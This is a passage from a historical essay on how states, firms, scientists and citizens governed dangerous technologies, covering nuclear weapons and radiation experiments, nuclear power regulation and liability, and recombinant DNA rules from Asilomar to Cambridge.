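In April 1952 the State Department set up a five-member panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Bush. The panel proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November, and seeking a ban on such tests, which each side could monitor from a distance. It argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and make them hurry. Bush added that an outgoing government should not make the world more dangerous for its successor three days before an election.

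Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. In October the National Security Council dismissed the proposal, and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw it, just as he had never seen Szilard's petition. But he let it be known that he would welcome a short delay past the election if someone found a technical reason. A commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for such a reason, but the weather suited the original date. The test went ahead then and destroyed an island.

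Dissent also carried personal risks. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

### Experiments on people

The US government announced the hydrogen bomb publicly, but Americans learned much more slowly that it had used some of them as experimental subjects. In January 1994, after newspapers reported that doctors had injected patients with plutonium, President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to search the records.

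In October 1995 the committee reported that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers and probably harmed nobody. But between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how fast the body excretes it, and so set safety limits for workers. The patients could not benefit, and the records suggested that the doctors had told at most one of them the truth.

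Ignorance of medical ethics does not fully explain this. In 1947 the commission's general manager wrote that research on patients required their informed consent and some prospect of benefit, but his staff did little to spread or enforce the rule. In 1953 the secretary of defense adopted strict consent rules based on the Nuremberg Code, which judges had written at the trial of Nazi doctors. He classified the rules top secret, so many of the researchers bound by them could not read them.

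The committee blamed officials and doctors for failing to protect people in research that offered them no medical benefit. It also found that officials had hidden some experiments to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect national security. A 1947 commission memorandum gave these reasons explicitly. Clinton apologised, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 people who had been injected, 11 of whom had died.

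### Fallout and the right to sue

The commission began exploding atomic bombs in the Nevada desert in 1951. By 1962 it had detonated more than 100 in the open air, and wind had carried radioactive dust over farms and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Nearly 1,200 people later sued the United States over about 500 deaths and injuries. In *Allen v. United States*, Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 sample claims. In 1984 he found for the government in 14, found against it in nine and left one open.

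Jenkins found that the commission had measured exposure at random instead of person by person and had given radiation badges to only some residents. It had decided against testing milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". He found that such failures had caused cancers among the plaintiffs.

The families lost on appeal because they were suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1940s law, waives part of the government's sovereign immunity, as Cass explains in *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act* (1987). It lets people sue the government over an official's negligence much as they could sue a private person. But it excludes claims about a "discretionary function", roughly an official's use of policy judgement, even if the official abused that judgement.

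Jenkins had drawn a line between high-level policy, such as whether to test, and the lower-level work of measuring fallout and warning people. Shortly after his ruling, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of line in a case about aircraft inspection. The nature of the conduct mattered, it held, and the rank of the official did not. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, then reasoned as follows:

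1. Congress had told the commission to protect health but left it to decide how.
2. The commission's safety plans were therefore policy judgements.
3. Nobody had shown that staff had disobeyed a specific instruction in those plans.
4. Immunity therefore applied, and whether the officials had been negligent was irrelevant.

Logan accepted that the government probably could have made better plans and might escape liability for injuries a private party would have to pay for. His colleague Monroe McKay agreed with the result but called the Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise" except in minor accidents. An awkward consequence of the ruling was that staff could not breach precise safety duties if their agency had set none.

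Suing the contractors did not help either. In 1984 Congress replaced them with the United States as the defendant in suits over the tests. A federal court in California then dismissed such cases because the government was immune, and an appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the *Allen* case in 1988, which left compensation to Congress. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised and offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in listed downwind counties, and $100,000 to sick uranium miners. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their disease. In 2000 Congress added mill workers and ore haulers, along with more diseases and counties. The programme had paid about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for downwind residents to $100,000 and extended eligibility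 to people in New Mexico, where the first atomic test took place in 1945.

This compensation came through a political decision almost 40 years after the first Nevada test. That was too late for people who had died in the meantime, though some of their families could benefit.

### Rocky Flats: one agency raids another

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned it, and a private contractor, Rockwell International, ran it. The department long maintained that atomic energy law exempted its weapons plants from ordinary rules on hazardous waste, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected the claim in 1984.

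On 6 June 1989 some 70 agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency entered the plant with a warrant to search for evidence of illegal waste disposal. They had arranged the visit on the pretext of a briefing about a terrorist threat. Plutonium production stopped that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

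The raid succeeded because the Environmental Protection Agency had a law to enforce and was not responsible for producing bombs. But when members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals, including Energy Department officials, prosecutors refused. Also in 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the department for past violations of waste and water law. Congress waived that immunity for hazardous waste a few months later.

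The plant's neighbours did somewhat better in court than the fallout victims. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *McKay v. United States* (1983), an appeals court held that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for contaminating nearby land. A later group of landowners sued the contractors in 1990 and settled in 2016 for $375 million, which taxpayers paid because the government had promised to cover the contractors' losses.

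### Sverdlovsk: a state without courts or press

American victims could at least sue, read a judgment and lobby legislators, which Soviet citizens could not do to any effect. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, and then secretly enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

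In early April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security police, took away hospital records. Soviet officials repeated the story abroad for years, and some Western scientists found it plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check the Soviet account.

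Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which suggested that the victims had inhaled anthrax. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

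A decision-maker confirmed the cause 13 years later, after the state he had served collapsed. No court tried anyone for the release. Russia granted the victims' families better pensions in 1992.

### Nixon stops a programme

The United States had germ weapons until President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He confined biological research to defence and ordered the destruction of the stocks, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. No treaty or court required him to do this. During a government-wide review by his staff before the 1969 decision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability and civilian scientists argued against one.

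He gave up less than it may seem, because germ weapons were slow and unpredictable and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation instead. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so the United States had reason to discourage them. He also faced outside pressure. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and Congress had begun asking about chemical and biological weapons. Still, the United States ended a working weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

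In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that Central Intelligence Agency officers had kept a small store of shellfish toxin in breach of Nixon's order. Although a president could end the programme by order, confirming that it had ended required a legislature that could question the agency.

### State control, secrecy and the missing regulator

Uranium mining helps to separate these causes. Private companies did most of the digging in the American West, and the mines were not secret, but the commission was the only lawful buyer of their ore. Government doctors knew by the early 1950s that radon gas in the mines was probably dangerous, but they had agreed not to alarm the miners in return for access to them. The commission argued that it had no power over mine safety, since the Act of 1946 let it license ore only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature". Ventilation would have removed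 much of the danger. Clinton's committee concluded that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer. A separate regulator could probably have prevented many of those deaths without any change of ownership.

Secrecy caused more of the harm around the Nevada test site. In 1951 fallout from the first nuclear tests there reached Rochester, New York, where it threatened to spoil Kodak's film. The company complained, and the Atomic Energy Commission began to warn film manufacturers before tests. Families downwind got no comparable warning. Unlike them, Kodak had instruments that detected the fallout and lawyers who could press its complaint.

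Responsibility for the human experiments is harder to assign to the state alone. University hospitals gave many of the injections. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a private university, fed boys at a state school Quaker Oats cereal containing radioactive tracers. The company and the commission funded the work. Private institutions were therefore willing to carry out such experiments, and the government supplied funds and the means of hiding some of the experiments.

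State control itself caused two problems. One was the government's legal immunity, which defeated the fallout victims' claims even after a judge had examined the evidence and found for them. The other was military rivalry. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb largely because the Soviet Union might build one, and an independent safety inspector would have had no say in that decision.

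## 1954 to 2012: private nuclear power under a state licence

The Atomic Energy Commission ran its weapons plants without an outside inspector. In civilian nuclear power, by contrast, private companies could own reactors but needed a public authority's permission to build and run them.

Congress allowed private nuclear power under a government licence in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the regulator itself, trace the Act mostly to fear that the Soviet Union would win prestige and allies by developing civilian reactors first. Electricity companies were less eager, because reactors cost more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore offered them free research and waived its charges for fuel, which the government still owned.

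### What a licence required

A company needed the commission's permission twice. It first applied for a construction permit, describing the plant's site, design, safety features and plan of operation. The commission's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each reviewed the application. The commissioners could grant the permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, even if some safety questions remained open. Once the company had built the plant, it needed an operating licence before it could load fuel.

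The company could decide to start and fund a reactor, but the commission could refuse permission at two points. By the second point, the company had already spent its money, and the commission was under pressure to show that private nuclear power was succeeding. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation".

The weakness showed within a year. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a new design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The expert panel reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission was still considering the application when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. In August the commission granted a conditional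 permit by three votes to one. It refused to give the governor of Michigan the panel's report, and offered Congress's Joint Committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential.

Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, responded with amendments that gave the panel a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The commission disliked all three changes. It accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill on accident insurance that it badly wanted. (Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel did melt, in 1966, but without harming the public.)

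### Why Congress split the commission

Reactor orders boomed in the mid-1960s, and the new plants were several times larger than any that had operated. Between 1965 and 1970, the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent. Utilities complained about delays, and one executive compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition.

Larger reactors also undermined the assumption that the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, would hold in radioactive material even if the fuel melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that a meltdown in a large reactor might breach the shell. Safety then depended on emergency pumps that would flood an overheating core with water. When researchers in Idaho tested this emergency cooling on a small model in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the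 broken pipe without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the pumps would fail. But the commission tried to keep the result secret, even from the Joint Committee, and issued interim rules hoping to avoid a public debate. According to Walker and Wellock, this supported critics who said that the commission cared more about promoting reactors than about safety.

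In 1974 Congress split the commission into two new agencies, one for research and development and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to regulate civilian nuclear power. Distrust of the old commission was one reason. Another was that President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, hoping it would approve plants faster.

### The Price–Anderson Act

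Companies in the 1950s also objected to nuclear power because they could not get enough insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for at most $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but much less than a bad accident might cost. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load fuel until Congress settled the insurance question. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant already under construction.

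In the Price–Anderson Act of that year, Congress promised $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance and capped liability at the total. Anderson had picked the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". From 1975 Congress replaced the government's share with contributions from the reactor owners themselves. Money for the victims of an accident would now come from these sources, in order:

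1. **The site's own insurance.** Owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site. The policy pays for injury, damage to property and some environmental clean-up, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.
2. **All the other owners.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, every large power reactor in the country owes an equal share of the rest, up to about $158.0 million per reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. Owners pay this only after an accident, in annual instalments.
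3. **Whatever Congress decides.** Above these sums the owners owe nothing more, and victims depend on a new law.

With 95 reactors, the shared layer comes to about $15 billion. The American Nuclear Society puts the total for both layers at about $16.1 billion. Most of the difference comes from a 5 percent surcharge that the law allows on each reactor's share.

The objection to the cap is that if companies called a disaster remote but would not risk their assets on it, they had little right to risk their neighbours' homes. People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas took a version of this argument to the Supreme Court, which upheld the cap in 1978. The best reply is that unlimited liability would have been worth little to the neighbours, since a utility can pay no more than it has. A fund of $16 billion is larger than most single owners could raise after losing a reactor. This reply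 defends the Act as a way to compensate victims, but it does not address deterrence.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when a firm could cause more harm than it could pay for. In his model a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L cannot lose more than y. If it cares only about its average return, it will therefore minimise x + p(x)y and spend too little on care.

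Suppose that a firm worth $1 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. But the firm can pay no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is only 1 percent of that, or $10 million a year. Liability alone therefore gives the firm reason to spend no more than $10 million a year on precautions. A safety system that cost $50 million a year and removed the risk entirely would be well worth it for society, but installing it would leave the firm $40 million a year worse off. The firm's calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $1 trillion.

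The same shortfall also distorts the decision whether to build a plant. A plant that earned $100 million a year before accident costs would be worth running for its owner even if it imposed $1 billion a year in expected harm on other people.

Shavell considered several remedies, none of them complete:

- **A negligence rule** makes the firm liable only if it took less than proper care. This sharpens the incentive, because proper care removes the liability altogether. But a firm that expects to lose $10 million a year will still prefer negligence to spending $50 million.
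- **Compulsory insurance** makes the firm pay for the whole expected harm through its premiums. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, so the plant would close unless it earned at least that much. This works if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they cannot, the firm may take less care than it would with its own assets at stake. Shavell's example is a utility that saves on staff training because its insurer will not notice.
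- **A minimum level of assets** keeps out firms that could not pay for an accident. As Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out, it may also keep out firms that ought to take part. A firm might easily afford the expected harm without being able to cover the worst case.

Licensing also requires a firm to take precautions before anyone is hurt, however much or little it is worth. The regulator can make the $50 million safety system a condition of running the plant, and can close the plant if the firm does not maintain the system. This works only if the regulator knows what to require. A firm that follows every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so licensing does not by itself stop firms from building plants that do more expected harm than good.

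Price–Anderson makes licensing even more important. Under the Act, the owner of a single reactor owes victims at most about $158 million beyond its insurance. At the 1 percent risk in the example, that is an expected cost of about $1.6 million a year, compared with $10 million under ordinary liability. But an accident can also destroy the reactor, which gives owners another strong reason to avoid one.

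### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the core. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months. The control panel did not show clearly what was happening. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the signs and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

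The containment building, which the regulator had required, held and protected the public from a mistake that neither the company nor the regulator had prepared for. Very little radiation escaped, including fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people nonetheless left their homes over five days, amid conflicting statements from officials and the company. The first layer of insurance covered the claims and legal costs, which eventually came to about $71 million.

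President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It found that the split of 1974 had changed less than Congress intended. The NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had "not given primary consideration to overall safety issues". An NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still basically geared to nurturing the industry. The NRC could also label a problem common to many plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it.

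There had been a warning before the accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow, though the reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the NRC had known about many of the underlying deficiencies for some time. The regulator had the power to act on them but did not consider most of them important.

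Afterwards the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and set up an office to study operating experience. It also stopped issuing operating licences for several months.

### How the industry came to inspect itself

Kemeny's commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards as well. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's first head was a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

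About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who know what good operation looks like and are hard to fool. The team watches crews at work, looks for bad habits as well as broken rules, and grades the plant. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why companies listened to INPO anyway.

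INPO reports its findings to the utility's chief executive, who cannot then claim ignorance. At a private yearly meeting, its president also showed the assembled chief executives how their plants ranked, which embarrassed those with poor results in front of their peers. Utilities also had a financial reason to do well. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own, insures the plants themselves against damage. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. This let insurers see how careful a firm was, as Shavell's argument requires.

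The companies also had reason to worry about one another's reactors. Three Mile Island had turned the public against reactors that had nothing wrong with them, and another accident might close them all. Under Price–Anderson, every owner would also have to help pay for the damage.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment of its management, and early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. INPO could not make the company act until the NRC had shown that the plant might stay closed.

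INPO therefore differs from strict self-governance. A utility cannot easily leave or ignore it, because the insurer and the NRC would notice. But it answers almost entirely to the industry. Its plant reports are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse a campaign group's request for reports it had received from INPO. Secrecy may make plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it prevents people living nearby from learning the plant's grade. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, so the decline cannot all be credited to INPO.

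### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The two worst accidents in civilian nuclear power happened under different forms of ownership. The Soviet state designed, built and ran the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, while the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a shareholder-owned private company, owned Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl lost control of a reactor after switching off safety systems for a test. An explosion blew the reactor open, and unlike American plants, it had no containment building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Soviet officials told foreign experts that summer that the operators were mainly to blame, but the reactor also had a dangerous flaw. Inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase its power. Engineers had seen this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the crew at Chernobyl.

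The Soviet Union had a nuclear safety committee, but it was set up only in 1983 and had little power over the ministries that designed and ran reactors. No newspaper or court could press safety concerns on its behalf. The government announced the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, when a Swedish plant had already detected the fallout. A Soviet court sent the plant's managers to labour camps. The state, which had approved the reactor's design, paid for resettlement and medical care at home but gave other countries no compensation.

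On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami of about 14 metres cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima, and three of them melted down. In 2008, staff at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the site, which was designed for about 6. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher wall. They gave the result to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), four days before the tsunami.

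Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission described NISA's relationship with the company as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was meant to control. In one case from the 1990s, a government safety body decided that companies did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had similarly combined promotion and regulation in one agency before 1974.

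The first of these disasters happened at a publicly owned plant and the second at a privately owned one, so neither kind of ownership protects against a severe accident on its own. Comparing the two cannot show which kind is safer, because the reactors, causes and countries all differed. In both cases, nobody independent of the plants' promoters could force the operator to fix a known danger. The NRC's record before Three Mile Island shows that formally separating the regulator from the promoters would not have been enough. A regulator also needs staff who can find faults themselves and the willingness to close a plant over them.

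A government can submit its own plants to such a regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, needs NRC licences like any private utility. In 1975 a worker using a candle to check for air leaks at its Browns Ferry plant started a fire that nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment. The NRC could investigate and demand changes.

The conduct of individual companies also mattered. Japan's weak regulator left each utility to decide how high to build its plants. Tohoku Electric, another private utility, built Onagawa on higher ground than TEPCO chose for Fukushima Daiichi, after one of its engineers insisted on it. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake but survived the tsunami.

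Ownership made more difference after the accidents. Japanese residents could sue TEPCO, and Japanese law set no cap on its liability. But the company had only 120 billion yen of cover for the site, and the claims have since come to more than 10 trillion yen. TEPCO could not have paid its victims and stayed in business, so the government lent it the money through a public fund, which TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are to repay over decades. The government also took majority control of the company in 2012.

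## 1973 to 2000: scientists, firms and programmers act outside state programmes

From the 1970s, biologists and programmers made important decisions about genetic engineering and encryption outside any state programme. These technologies were harder for governments to license than nuclear reactors, which are few, large and hard to hide. Genetic engineering could be done in a university laboratory, and encryption software could be copied onto a floppy disk. Business also replaced government as the main funder of American research during this period.

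### Who pays for research

In 1964 the federal government paid for 67 percent of all research and development in the United States, and business paid for 31 percent. Business overtook the government in 1980, and by 2022 it paid for 75 percent and the government for 18 percent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates that the shares were similar in 2024, when business funded $592 billion of a total of $792 billion in 2017 dollars, and the government funded $148 billion, or 19 percent.

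Federal research and development spending more than doubled after inflation between 1960 and 2019, but business spending rose to more than 15 times its 1960 level (Sargent and Gallo 2021, *The Global Research and Development Landscape*). The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research in 2024, providing 40 percent of the total, while business provided 34 percent (NCSES, *Executive Summary*).

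Private funding of research weakened the government's control over which technologies were developed and how safely the work was done. Between 1955 and 1966, defence and space flight took 81 percent of the growth in federal research funding, so the president and Congress largely chose which dangerous technologies Americans would develop. A company can start such work simply because it expects customers. An agency that pays for research can attach safety conditions to its grants and withdraw the money if a laboratory ignores them, but it usually needs a law to bind a firm that spends its own money.

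These shares cover all research, from missiles to consumer products, so they only roughly indicate who controls dangerous research. Genetic engineering shows the problem more directly, because the first federal rules on it were conditions of grants.

### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple method for copying foreign genes in bacteria, which many laboratories could use for such experiments.

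That summer, scientists at a conference voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines.

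The committee could not enforce any of this, yet nobody has reported a violation. Several of its members led the field and gave up a chance to get further ahead. Their sacrifice was limited, however, because the pause lasted about seven months and did not cover most recombinant DNA work.

### What Asilomar agreed

The letter had also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists", according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most of the roughly 140 participants were molecular biologists. The organisers, all scientists, also invited a few lawyers and over a dozen journalists, but nobody to represent laboratory technicians or people who lived near laboratories. They limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving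 out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the participants' agreement that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They agreed that precautions should be strictest at the start and change as evidence came in. Researchers would rely on physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, and on biological ones, mainly bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

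| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Staff-only access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating an agent that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the room, so that air flows in; weakened bacteria |
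| High | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; batches of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products | Postponement |

Nobody could measure most of these risks, so the participants had to judge them by what the DNA might contain. For instance, they put random fragments of mammal and bird DNA in the moderate-risk class because such DNA was more likely than frog DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

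The participants had legal as well as scientific reasons for caution. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that people who caught an infection from a laboratory could sue the researchers and their universities.

### Rules that came with the money

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They labelled the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4, banned some experiments and required each institution to set up a biohazards committee. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the NIH now regulated work it also promoted, although it published its rules and debated them in public.

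The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. One such company was Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant bacteria. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the rules to industry, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Companies generally said they would comply, and from 1980 the NIH ran a voluntary scheme to review their plans while protecting trade secrets. Companies had reason to take part, because an accident would have exposed them to lawsuits and probably revived the bills.

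A university laboratory committed the best-known breach. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from the journal *Science*.

The rules also slowed some researchers more than others. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military site, because copying human insulin DNA required more containment than they had at home. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech and its partners had meanwhile built the insulin gene from chemicals, which faced looser restrictions under the guidelines than DNA from human cells. In September they announced that their bacteria had made human insulin.

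### The citizens of Cambridge

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the work. At a second hearing in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

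The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view.

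The board could only give advice, but it could request reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), see plans for P3 laboratories and hire its own experts if Sullivan agreed. According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council wrote the recommendations into law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for it (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*).

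The additions were modest. Cambridge City Council required laboratories to train all their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee. But Harvard and MIT now had to satisfy a body that did not fund them, and the law covered companies too. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). When the council tightened the rules the next year, councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Biotechnology firms still moved to Cambridge, which became one of the industry's main centres.

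In Bovens's terms, the city had created a forum that could question the researchers, backed by a council that could impose consequences. This followed the participation view by giving a say to the people who might catch an infection. Its weakness was that researchers who disliked the law could move their laboratory to the next town.

### Praise and criticism of Asilomar

Admirers point out that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was hurt, and let journalists watch their debates. They also designed rules that could change, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 after experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. Recombinant DNA work has caused no known epidemic.

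Some critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the rules as a costly response to an imaginary danger. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, even though the questions went well beyond their technical competence. Others suspected that the scientists had acted mainly to keep Congress from regulating them.

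Watson's complaint depends on hindsight, since nobody in 1974 had the evidence that later made the risk look small. Kennedy's is harder to answer, because the organisers decided which risks counted and left out the use of genetic engineering for weapons, which the Soviet Union was about to pursue. Soviet scientists attended the conference. In the years that followed, the secret Soviet weapons programme engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme, but the scientists who succeeded in restraining their own profession did not restrain researchers working in secret for a military.

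### A programmer releases PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments did most of the serious work on it until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

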